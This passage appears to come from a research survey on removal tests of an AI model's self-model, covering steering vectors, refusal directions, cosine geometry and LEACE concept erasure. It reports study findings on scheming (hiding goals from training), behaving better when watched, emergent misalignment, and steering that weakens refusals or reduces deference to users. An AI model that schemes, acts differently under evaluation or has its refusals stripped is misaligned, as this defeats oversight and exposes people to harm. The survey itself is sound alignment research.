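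Being an AI assistant and behaving well can vary independently in text too. One can write about an AI that helps plan a burglary, or a human locksmith who refuses to. Averaging over equal numbers of all four combinations of AI or human and good or bad conduct would bring $\Delta_g$ close to zero, so better data is the remedy for this kind of overlap. The remedy is imperfect because a model may represent a criminal AI as a fictional character rather than as itself behaving badly.

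The crudest contrast is between a base model and its assistant version. Maczan averaged each model's activations on questions about itself and drew a line from the base version's average to that of the assistant version with its chat template. Without the template, the assistant version fell 38% of the way along the line on average. Maczan treats this only as supporting evidence, because the line captures every difference between the base version and the assistant with its template. Ablating the line as if it were the self-model direction would therefore remove much of what the model learned in post-training.

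Sparse autoencoders avoid some of this because nobody has to choose two sets of texts to subtract. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on data that contained no conversations in the model's chat format, so the autoencoder could not learn from such conversations that the assistant identity and good conduct go together. For a few features, the researchers also computed difference vectors from the same handful of examples that had led them to the feature. They could not interpret any of these vectors, and most failed to steer the model as expected, though more examples might have helped. However, the language model itself had learned from chats, and an autoencoder cannot undo an overlap in that model.

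### Shared function

A model may also compute its conduct from its self-model. For example, it might refuse a request because the conversation is with an AI assistant and AI assistants decline such requests. An early layer would represent the assistant, and a later layer would read that representation and write the refusal direction. Ablating the assistant direction would then end the refusals even if the two directions were exactly perpendicular, so a cosine of zero between them does not rule out that refusal depends on the self-model.

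Another possibility is that a single mechanism produces both the conduct and the model's account of it. The evidence comes from research on behavioral self-awareness, which Betley, Bao and colleagues define in *Tell me about yourself* as a model's ability to describe its own behavioral policies without relying on examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on consistently risk-seeking or consistently risk-averse decisions. The models could then describe the pattern, although nothing in the training examples had described it.

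Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. When they restricted the add-on to one layer, it added a vector along almost the same direction at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a single vector instead of the add-on. On questions about the model's own attitude to risk, the vector did at least as well as the add-on, so one vector was enough to produce both the choices and the self-description.

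After the researchers trained the model to play safe, the vector they extracted from the add-on pointed toward words such as "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the model already had a general representation of caution, which many of its circuits read from, and that training only amplified it. They call this hypothesis fuzzy, and the vectors they extracted for their other tasks were not interpretable in this way.

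An interim report on the same Gemma experiments looked for a separate awareness mechanism. It compared four sets of ten questions:

- questions about the model's own attitude to risk;
- the same questions reworded to avoid "you";
- choices between a risky and a safe option in an unfamiliar format;
- choices in the format used for training.

The researchers added the vector at each layer in turn, at various strengths. The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets, and removing "you" made little difference. They concluded that there may be no separate mechanism. But each set had only ten questions, and two mechanisms could occupy the same layers.

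The result could also occur even if the model hardly represents itself at all. If the vector makes every answer more risk-seeking, it will also make the model describe its own preferences as more risk-seeking. The self-description would be accurate, but only because the vector had changed both the description and the model's choices.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found similar results for two more habits: writing insecure code and maneuvering a user into saying a particular word. With a single trained vector, models correctly described the habit in 87% of responses for insecure code and about 61% to 66% for the word game, close to or above the figures for a one-layer add-on.

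The vectors for different habits had little in common. Cosines between the vectors for risky choices and insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Bozoukov and colleagues call this near zero, although the extremes are well beyond chance for a space with thousands of dimensions. More convincingly, removing the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors left self-description at 92% or higher. One habit's vector produced the other's self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. There seems to be no general direction here that a researcher could ablate to remove self-awareness of every habit.

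None of these experiments shows that a self-description causes conduct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closer. It studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. The researchers started with a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They collected this model's statements about itself and fine-tuned copies of the original model on them. These copies became misaligned at slightly higher rates than the model that made the statements, while training on the original GPT-4.1's statements had no similar effect. The researchers acknowledge that the result might be explained by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated outputs.

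A model's self-description does not always change with its conduct. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves as more harmful after training misaligned them, and less so after further training realigned them. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that conduct and self-description can diverge, depending on the subject matter of the fine-tuning. The link looks even weaker for ordinary dispositions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own traits with their behavior in test scenarios, and for several traits, higher self-ratings were associated with less of the corresponding behavior. The case for a shared mechanism is therefore strongest for narrow habits that researchers have just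 trained into a model, and it may not extend to an assistant's everyday helpfulness and refusals.

### Which overlaps mislead a removal test

Superposition and correlated training both confound tests that ablate a model's self-model features. Either can make the model behave worse after the ablation even if its good conduct doesn't depend on the self-model.

If the model computes refusal from its self-model, the fall in refusal after ablation reflects the dependence that the test is meant to detect, so it would be a mistake to try to eliminate it as collateral damage. A researcher who kept searching until they could ablate a self-model direction without changing conduct would guarantee the conclusion that conduct doesn't depend on the self-model.

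Entanglement is harder to interpret when it comes from a common mechanism. If a general representation of risk drives both a model's choices and its descriptions of them, ablating that representation changes both, although neither depends on the other. The choices do depend on the representation of risk, but whether that representation counts as part of the self-model is partly a matter of definition. A researcher could learn more by changing only what the model represents about itself and checking whether its choices also change, but this isn't possible with a single vector that controls both.

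Direct damage is easier to rule out when the researcher knows the direction that carries refusal. Subtracting from the self-model direction its component along $w$ gives

$$u' = u - (u\cdot w)\,w$$

Ablating $u'$ (scaled to unit length) does not change the readout along $w$ at that layer. It would still remove most of the input to any later computation that turns the self-model into refusal, unless $u$ and $w$ were nearly parallel. If refusal falls, overlap with $w$ cannot explain it, though overlap with another direction that refusal needs, such as one for recognizing harm, still could.

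### Why a cosine depends on the choice of geometry

This arithmetic relies on the ordinary dot product, but Park and colleagues showed that the standard training objective does not favor it over other inner products. A model's output probabilities depend on dot products between its final activation and a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Transforming the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the word vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the angles within each set.

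For example, suppose that in two dimensions the self-model direction is $(1,0)$ and the refusal direction is $(0,1)$, so their cosine is 0. A shear that sends each point $(x,y)$ to $(x+y,\,y)$ leaves the self-model direction at $(1,0)$ but moves the refusal direction to $(1,1)$, which raises the cosine to 0.71. If whatever reads these activations compensates for the shear, the model's outputs do not change.

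Park and colleagues propose a different inner product for the word vectors:

$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, y$$

Here $\gamma$ is the vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, and $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ describes how these vectors vary. They chose this form so that concepts that can vary independently would be perpendicular. In LLaMA-2, most pairs among the 27 concepts they tested were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different pairs of languages, were not. This result is weaker evidence for the choice than it looks. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite the objection that almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and that the rescaling can itself produce the effect.

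Park and colleagues also did not address the intermediate layers, where most ablations take place. The ordinary dot product is easier to justify there. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that many models use RMSNorm, a step that rescales activations by their ordinary length before they enter a layer. A shear would change those lengths and so, in general, the output, while a rotation would change neither and would also preserve cosines. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* adds a theoretical reason, showing in a simplified model that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can favor a geometry in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense.

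The meaning of a cosine depends on where it is measured. Yao and colleagues show that inside an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, the two sets of vectors that the head compares can be transformed without changing what the model does. Cosines computed there therefore describe one particular set of weights rather than the model's function. The transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines measured in that stream.

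They also warn against treating a probe and a difference in means as the same kind of object just because both are lists of numbers. A difference in means is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule for scoring activations. The two change in opposite ways under the shear. These changes cancel in the dot product of a refusal probe and a self-model displacement, but the cosine between them depends on the geometry. The dot product measures how far a given step along the self-model direction moves the refusal score, which is more relevant to a removal test than the angle is.

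## Measured overlap with refusal, sycophancy and agency

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of overlap between a self-model and refusal. The researchers steered six open-weight chat models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward and away from nine traits, including self-awareness, survival instinct and sycophancy (telling people what they seem to want to hear). They then counted how often each model gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests.

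### Self-awareness and refusal

The researchers computed each steering vector as a difference in means over multiple-choice questions. They ran the model on every question twice, once with the letter of the answer that fits the trait and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They computed the refusal direction separately, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

Steering Qwen2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised its rate of unsafe replies from 4% to 42%. General confusion is an unlikely cause, because the model's score on the MMLU knowledge benchmark fell by only one point under the strongest steering. But this increase is an extreme case. Without an attack on the model's refusals, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points, and the average change for this model across all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points. Combining steering with either of two standard attacks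 produced much larger changes.

The self-awareness vector pointed away from the refusal direction, and adding the vector made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests. Subtracting it had roughly the opposite effect on safety. Such overlap can bias a removal test in either direction. For example, a researcher who subtracted the vector to make a model less self-aware would see it refuse more, and might wrongly conclude that self-awareness had been making it unsafe.

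The vector also covers only a small part of the self-model. Its dataset is called "self-awareness-good-text-model", which suggests questions about what a capable text model is like. A model could answer such questions without representing that it is being tested or that its answers might lead to retraining.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts how much steering with it increases unsafe replies. For each vector, they calculated how quickly unsafe replies increased with steering strength, and fitted a straight line relating this rate to the cosine. They also subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. The table shows how much of the variation in the rate across vectors the cosine explained, and how much the subtraction reduced the average change in unsafe replies.

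| Model | Explained, no attack | Explained, attack A | Explained, attack B | Average cut after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
| Llama 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

Under attack A, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. But removing the component that the cosine measures reduced the effect by only 11% to 25%.

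Each regression uses only nine vectors, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. A correlation of −0.92, which corresponds to 85% of the variance, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.66 to −0.98, or 43% to 97% of the variance. The six models are also not independent tests, since their vectors come from the same nine datasets. Still, the correlation was negative in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and attack condition, so the relationship is probably real.

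### How a cosine can predict an effect it mostly does not carry

Suppose that refusal depends equally on five perpendicular directions, of which researchers know one, and that each steering vector overlaps equally with all five. If one vector has a component of 0.1 along each direction and another has 0.2, their total effects on refusal are 0.5 and 1.0. The component along the known direction is always a fifth of the total, so it predicts the total perfectly, but removing it cuts the effect by only a fifth.

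Refusal seems to involve several directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated. In every model they tested, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions, though the effects became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), Wang reports that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions work about equally well.

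A follow-up by Li and Kasneci (2026), *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, further supports this explanation. They steered three models toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, then searched for the direction whose removal from a steering vector would best restore refusals while preserving the intended effect of steering. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the standard refusal direction reduced it to 18.8%, while removing the learned direction reduced it to 7.5%.

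This success with a single direction is compatible with refusal having five dimensions, because the part of any one vector that lies in a five-dimensional space is itself a single direction. Much of the damage to refusal was separable from the trait the researchers wanted to change, but the search can overcorrect. In Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of attacks fell to 15.7%, compared with 24.5% for the unsteered model, so the edited vector may have been strengthening refusal.

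Li and colleagues offer a second explanation, that later layers rebuild the component the edit removed. They steered Qwen 14B at layer 30 of 48. If the edited vector makes a request look less harmful at that layer, later layers will produce a weaker refusal signal, even though the vector has no component along the refusal direction. This effect would come from shared function, and removing more refusal directions at layer 30 would not prevent it.

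The experiment cannot determine how much of the remaining 75% to 89% comes from undiscovered refusal directions and how much from later layers. The part from undiscovered refusal directions would be collateral damage, but the part from later layers might not be.

Some of the remaining change is probably noise. The researchers averaged absolute changes, so random increases and decreases do not cancel out, and removing a component cannot eliminate them. In Qwen 3B, the average change before removal was only 1.4 to 3.7 points, or a few requests out of 100. Noise is less likely to explain the result for Qwen 14B under attack A, where removal reduced the average change from 20.6 points to 17.4.

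Removing components one at a time can understate their combined effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studied directions that change how a model describes its own attitude to risk. When the researchers removed one other family of self-report directions, these directions kept 72% of their effect on average. Removing all the other families together largely eliminated the effect, while removing the same number of random directions left it intact. So even if removing one refusal direction reduces an effect only modestly, removing several could reduce it much more. The size of the reduction also depends on the intervention. When Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) ablated neurons in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, preserving one refusal component restored about half of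 the lost refusal.

### Sycophancy, scheming and test recognition

A model that behaves better when watched might be scheming, which here means hiding its goals so training will not change them. It might also be sycophantic toward researchers, doing whatever they seem to expect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* examined whether internal features can distinguish these two motives in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

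The researchers selected autoencoder features that responded to short sentences expressing each motive. The sycophancy sentences were about evaluators' expectations, performing for an audience and getting good ratings, while the scheming sentences were about getting caught, protecting goals and the effects of training. They then steered the model with the ten most active features from each group.

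Researchers measured evaluation awareness with programming questions paired with text in either a technical, researcher-like style or an ordinary one. They told the model to include type hints (optional labels in Python code) if it suspected an evaluation, and to omit them otherwise. Steering with sycophancy features improved the model's ability to tell the two styles apart about as much as steering with scheming features did.

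Finding that a "scheming" feature increases test recognition does not show that the model looks for tests in order to scheme. Worse conduct after ablating test recognition would not identify the motive either, because a sycophantic model and a scheming one could both use that recognition.

Some of this overlap comes from how the features were selected. One sycophancy sentence reads "What would score highest with the human reviewers?", and several scheming sentences mention detection or feedback, so features that activate on either set could represent evaluation rather than sycophancy or scheming. A better comparison would include features for flattering ordinary users and unrelated features with the same steering strength.

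Another experiment did not require choosing features. The researchers fine-tuned four models on a general sycophancy dataset, and all four became better at recognizing the researcher-like style, although the improvement was statistically significant in only three. This suggests that the link between sycophancy and test recognition extends beyond the selected features, but it does not show that sycophancy explains any particular case of good behavior.

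The case against scheming is weaker. The researchers compared responses that the model believed were monitored with ones it believed were private. Features for ratings differed most, appearing in 13.7% of the first group and 8.6% of the second. The standard errors were 3.8 and 2.9 points, so this difference could easily be chance. Features for getting caught were the most active group in both conditions. The researchers take the small difference in these features between conditions as evidence against scheming, but a scheming model might consider the risk of detection in both. They acknowledge that their results do not rule scheming out.

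### Perpendicular directions can change the same behavior

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found that steering vectors for different traits can change more than their own trait even when they are perpendicular. The model tested was a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, using about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters.

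Yap trained probes on autoencoder activations for five traits and converted the probes into steering vectors. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086. The model then worked through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. The table gives each vector's effect in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). Autonomy means that the model never asked the user for help.

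| Steering vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector changed some other trait more than its own, and the persistence vector made the model less persistent. Yap concludes that all five mainly shift a single tendency to act independently rather than defer to the user. The vectors still differed in the kind of action they encouraged. With the tool-use vector at its most effective strength, 88% of the model's tool calls were web searches, while with the autonomy vector most calls were split between searching and running code.

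The evidence for a single tendency is weaker than it appears in the table. A run in which the model does nothing counts as autonomous because the model never asks for help. When Yap increased the autonomy vector's strength to 5, the model stopped using tools, which this measure would score as complete autonomy. The large autonomy figures for the persistence and risk-taking vectors may have the same cause, since both mostly suppressed activity. The tool-use column is more trustworthy, and in it the autonomy vector had a larger effect than the tool-use vector.

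Most of the cosines are also hard to interpret because they compare vectors from different layers. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors came from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065. Both made the model ask the user less often, but each had a modest effect on the other's measures.

In general, the angle between two vectors does not show whether both overlap with a third direction. For example, if later layers read a behavior along $(0.7, 0.7)$, adding either of the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ raises the readout by 0.7.

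Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B exactly perpendicular to the standard one. Ablating either of them reduced how strongly the other appeared in later activations. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if ablating $\mu$ leaves the activations' cosine with $\lambda$ unchanged at every layer examined,

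$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda\big)$$

and the same holds with the roles reversed. Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation at layer $l$, and $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}$ is the activation when $\mu$ is ablated throughout the model.

Researchers could check whether a self-model direction and the refusal direction are representationally independent before ablating either one. But independence would not guarantee that the two have separate effects on behavior. Wollschläger and colleagues found several representationally independent directions that each influence refusal, and ablating more of them together produced more unsafe answers.

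A larger cosine also does not guarantee a larger side effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with vectors for seven behaviors and measured how each vector changed the other six, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29 with signs included, but only 0.04 between their absolute values. The cosine may have predicted much more in Li and colleagues' experiments partly because they compared each vector with a direction selected for its control over refusal, and then measured refusal. Raj's cross-effects were also small on average, which left less to predict.

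Directions that overlap noticeably can still have largely separate effects. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares two directions in Gemma 2 9B with a cosine similarity of 0.252, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. Ablating the 250 autoencoder features most associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but did not affect refusals of questions about the model. Ablating the features for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%.

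That separation appeared only in the middle of the network. At a later layer, ablating the features for harmful requests also made the model more forthcoming about itself. The results are uncertain because each direction came from 10 prompts per category and each ablation test used 10 to 20. Even at the middle layer, ablating the features for questions about the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers, so the model disclosed little more than before.

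### How far the results carry over to larger models

Li and colleagues found that safety in larger Qwen2.5 models was more sensitive to a vector's alignment with refusal, but how much more depended on the conditions. Under attack B, the fitted slope steepened from −32 in the 3B model to −242 in the 32B model, compared with −22 to −29 without an attack. Extrapolating either trend to the largest commercial models would be speculative, especially since those models often reason at length before answering, unlike the Qwen2.5 models tested.

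Vectors built from multiple-choice questions may not have the same effect on free-form answers. Raj had another model rate written answers from 0 to 4 for the behavior each vector targeted. The average sycophancy rating changed as expected, from 1.35 when steered down to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. The corresponding averages for refusal were 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51, so steering toward refusal did not increase it. Hallucination rose when steered in either direction. The evidence is better for the self-awareness vector, which Li and Kasneci selected as one of the most steerable and evaluated on open-ended answers.

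The wording of the questions also affects the measured overlap. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt formats across 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B. Different formats produced different directions for the same trait, but these directions steered the model about equally well. A single cosine between "self-awareness" and refusal therefore partly depends on how the questions were written, and a researcher would need to repeat the measurement with other formats before attributing the result to the model.

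The percentages in these experiments could be very different in a larger model. But in a model of any size, a small cosine between two directions does not rule out side effects from removing one of them. This follows from arithmetic as well as from experiments on small models, so researchers have to measure the side effects.

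## Linear concept erasure with LEACE, step by step

Removing one direction can disturb another, so researchers want an edit that removes the self-model while moving the activations as little as possible. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for one. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that after the edit, no linear predictor can use the activations to improve its expected loss on the concept. They also proved that no other edit that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant achieves this with a smaller average squared change. Neither result guarantees that the edited model will behave as if it had lost only its self-model.

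### The algorithm

LEACE needs activations from one layer and a label for each activation. For evaluation awareness, the label $z$ might be $+1$ when the prompt is a test and $-1$ when it comes from real use.

1. Run the model on the labeled texts and record each activation $x$ with its label $z$.
2. Compute the mean activation $\mu$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \text{Cov}(x)$, which describes how the activations vary, and the vector $s = \text{Cov}(x, z)$, which describes how each number in the activation rises and falls with the label.
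3. Whiten the activations by subtracting $\mu$ and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that they vary equally in every direction.
4. Project out the direction that covaries with the label, which after whitening is $\Sigma^{-1/2}s$.
5. Unwhiten by multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, and add $\mu$ back.

For a label with two values, steps 3 to 5 combine into

$$r(x) = \mu + P(x-\mu), \qquad P = I - \frac{s\,s^\top \Sigma^{-1}}{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}$$

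(If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

The formula is easier to understand from the case where someone knows the label of every activation. One could then shift the test activations and the real-use activations until both groups had the same mean, and leave everything else alone. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. In a running model nobody knows the label, so LEACE has to estimate it. The vector $\Sigma^{-1}s$ contains the weights of the linear regression that best predicts $z$ from $x$. The vector $s$ is a multiple of the difference in means. If a share $p$ of the labels are $+1$,

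$$s = 2p(1-p)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

LEACE uses a probe to estimate how strongly the concept is present, then subtracts a corresponding amount of the difference in means. Ordinary ablation uses a single vector both to estimate the concept's strength and to remove it.

This also makes LEACE independent of the choice of geometry. Shearing the activations can change the cosine between two directions, and therefore the effect of ordinary ablation. The shear also changes $s$ and $\Sigma$, but in the LEACE formula these changes compensate exactly for the shear, so LEACE makes the same edit in either set of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues prove the related result that LEACE minimizes the average squared change under every inner product at once.

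When there are several labels, such as being an assistant, having been trained and being tested, $s$ becomes a matrix with one column per label. LEACE then removes at most one dimension for each label.

### Why zero covariance is enough against linear predictors

LEACE meets the condition

$$\text{Cov}(r(x), z) = 0$$

because $\text{Cov}(r(x), z) = Ps$, and multiplying out the formula for $P$ gives $Ps = s - s = 0$. Belrose and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to linear guardedness, the state in which no linear predictor can guess a concept better than a constant guess. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the cross-entropy used to train most probes.

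Zero covariance means that the two groups of activations have the same mean. A linear predictor's average score for a group is its score for the group's mean, so it gives both groups the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on each group is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). A predictor that always gives this score therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

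The converse is also true. If the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy. Linear guardedness therefore holds exactly when the means are equal.

This argument uses nothing but the means. The two groups can still differ in their spread, their shape or the way their coordinates combine.

### A two-coordinate example

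Suppose that a model has a self-model label $z$, which is $+1$ when it represents itself as an AI assistant and $-1$ otherwise. It also has a conduct label $y$, which is $+1$ when it represents a request as one to refuse and $-1$ otherwise. Each value is equally common, and the two labels agree 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6. The activation is simply $x = (z, y)$, so the true directions are perpendicular. The model is not short of space, and the only link between the two is in the data. Then

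$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and LEACE returns $(0,\ y - 0.6z)$.

For example, whitening turns the activation $(1, 1)$ into $(0.79, 0.79)$. The direction to project out is $(0.95, 0.32)$, and the whitened activation's component along it is 1. Subtracting this component leaves $(-0.16, 0.47)$, and unwhitening gives $(0, 0.4)$.

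The table compares LEACE with two simpler edits. Orthogonal projection removes the component along the difference in means, as ordinary ablation does. Deletion sets the first coordinate to zero, which removes the true self-model direction.

| Edit | Conduct coordinate afterward | Its covariance with $y$ | Its covariance with $z$ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $y$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
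| Deletion | $y$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Orthogonal projection | $0.74y - 0.44z$ | 0.47 | 0 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | $y - 0.6z$ | 0.64 | 0 | 1.36 |

Deletion leaves conduct intact but does not guard the self-model label, since anyone who knows $y$ can still guess $z$ correctly 80% of the time. LEACE and orthogonal projection both guard the label but damage the conduct coordinate, though LEACE damages it less.

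Both leave behind the same information, because orthogonal projection keeps only a rescaled copy of $y - 0.6z$ in each coordinate. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove a general version of this. If one retrains a linear classifier without regularization after the edit, any two projections that remove the same subspace lead to the same predictions. A removal test doesn't retrain anything, though. The later layers keep reading the conduct coordinate as they did before, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.47 matters. (Holstege and colleagues use this freedom to protect a second label.)

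LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that satisfies its condition, but this is not necessarily the smallest change in behavior. After LEACE, the conduct coordinate takes four values:

| Self-model $z$ | Conduct $y$ | Share of prompts | Conduct coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 40% | 0.4 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 10% | 1.6 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 10% | −1.6 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 40% | −0.4 |

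If a later layer triggers a refusal whenever this coordinate is above 0, the edit changes no decisions. But if the threshold is 0.5, which worked equally well before the edit, only the value 1.6 still triggers a refusal. The model then loses 80% of its refusals, on exactly the prompts where it represented itself as an assistant. Refusal in this model depends on $y$ alone, but a researcher who saw this result would naturally conclude that the self-model had been producing those refusals.

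The four values also determine $z$ completely. If the coordinate is between −1 and 1, $z$ has the same sign as the coordinate, and otherwise it has the opposite sign. A small network layer can compute this. For instance, with $u = y - 0.6z$,

$$z = 2.5u - 5\,\text{ReLU}(u - 0.6) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(-u - 0.6)$$

Before the edit, the conduct coordinate was $y$, so $z$ could be inferred from it only to the extent that $y$ and $z$ agree. LEACE cancels the correlation by subtracting $0.6z$ from that coordinate, which makes $z$ exactly recoverable from it.

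Even the linear guarantee does not rule out a linear classifier that beats chance. The sign of the conduct coordinate still matches $z$ 80% of the time, so a threshold at zero does much better than chance. An ordinary probe trained with cross-entropy would miss this, because the mismatches are four times as far from zero as the matches and four times as rare, so the two balance exactly in the loss. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which a classifier always gives the right answer a probability just above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its cross-entropy is hardly better than that of a coin flip. To check an erasure by accuracy or AUROC, a researcher therefore has to search for the threshold or direction that does best on that measure.

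### Ablating a direction as a special case

Orthogonal projection and LEACE would have agreed if the two labels had been uncorrelated. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *MidSteer*. Ablating a difference-in-means direction, which they call steering in erasure mode, coincides with LEACE if the activations have a mean of zero ($\mu = 0$) and an identity covariance matrix ($\Sigma = I$), meaning that each coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Whitening then does nothing, and $P$ becomes $I - ss^\top/\|s\|^2$, which subtracts the component along $s$.

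Real activations generally meet neither condition, and the mean alone can make a large difference. Suppose test prompts produce activations at 11 along some direction and real-use prompts produce activations at 9. Ablation moves both groups to 0, shifting every activation by about 10. LEACE moves both to 10, shifting every activation by 1. Both edits make the groups indistinguishable along that direction, but ablation may put the model in a state it has never been in before.

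Gaintseva and colleagues also consider subtracting twice the component, which reverses the covariance with the label instead of removing it. Applied to evaluation awareness, this would make tests look like real use and real use look like tests. When they used reversal to turn horses into motorcycles, it also worked in the other direction, and a request for a story about a motorcycle produced one about an old stallion.

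Their experiments suggest that correcting for covariance matters in practice. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat away from toxicity and had another model rate how well its output still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. At strength 3, ordinary steering scored 8.45 out of 10 and the LEACE version scored 8.47. At strength 5, ordinary steering fell to 3.11, while the LEACE version stayed at 8.47. Erasure corresponds to strength 1, well below both of these strengths, and the two methods may differ much less there.

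The LEACE edit doesn't have to slow the model down. Gaintseva and colleagues fold the edit into a layer's weights when that layer ends in a matrix multiplication.

### INLP, RLACE and mean projection

Three earlier methods pursue the same goal as LEACE. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats the process on what remains until new classifiers fail. RLACE trains an orthogonal projection against a classifier trained to recover the concept. Mean projection orthogonally projects out the difference in means, which is ordinary directional ablation. The last column of the table gives the conduct coordinate's covariance with $y$ in the two-coordinate example.

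| Method | Linear guardedness | Conduct covariance left |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Only after enough rounds | 1 after one round, 0 after two |
| RLACE | Approximate, if training succeeds | 0.47 |
| Mean projection | Exact on the fitting data | 0.47 |
| LEACE | Exact on the fitting data | 0.64 |

INLP does worst here because it removes the wrong vector. The best classifier for $z$ uses only the first coordinate, so the first round deletes that coordinate and leaves $y$ intact. But $y$ still predicts $z$, so the second round deletes $y$ too, and the model loses the conduct coordinate altogether.

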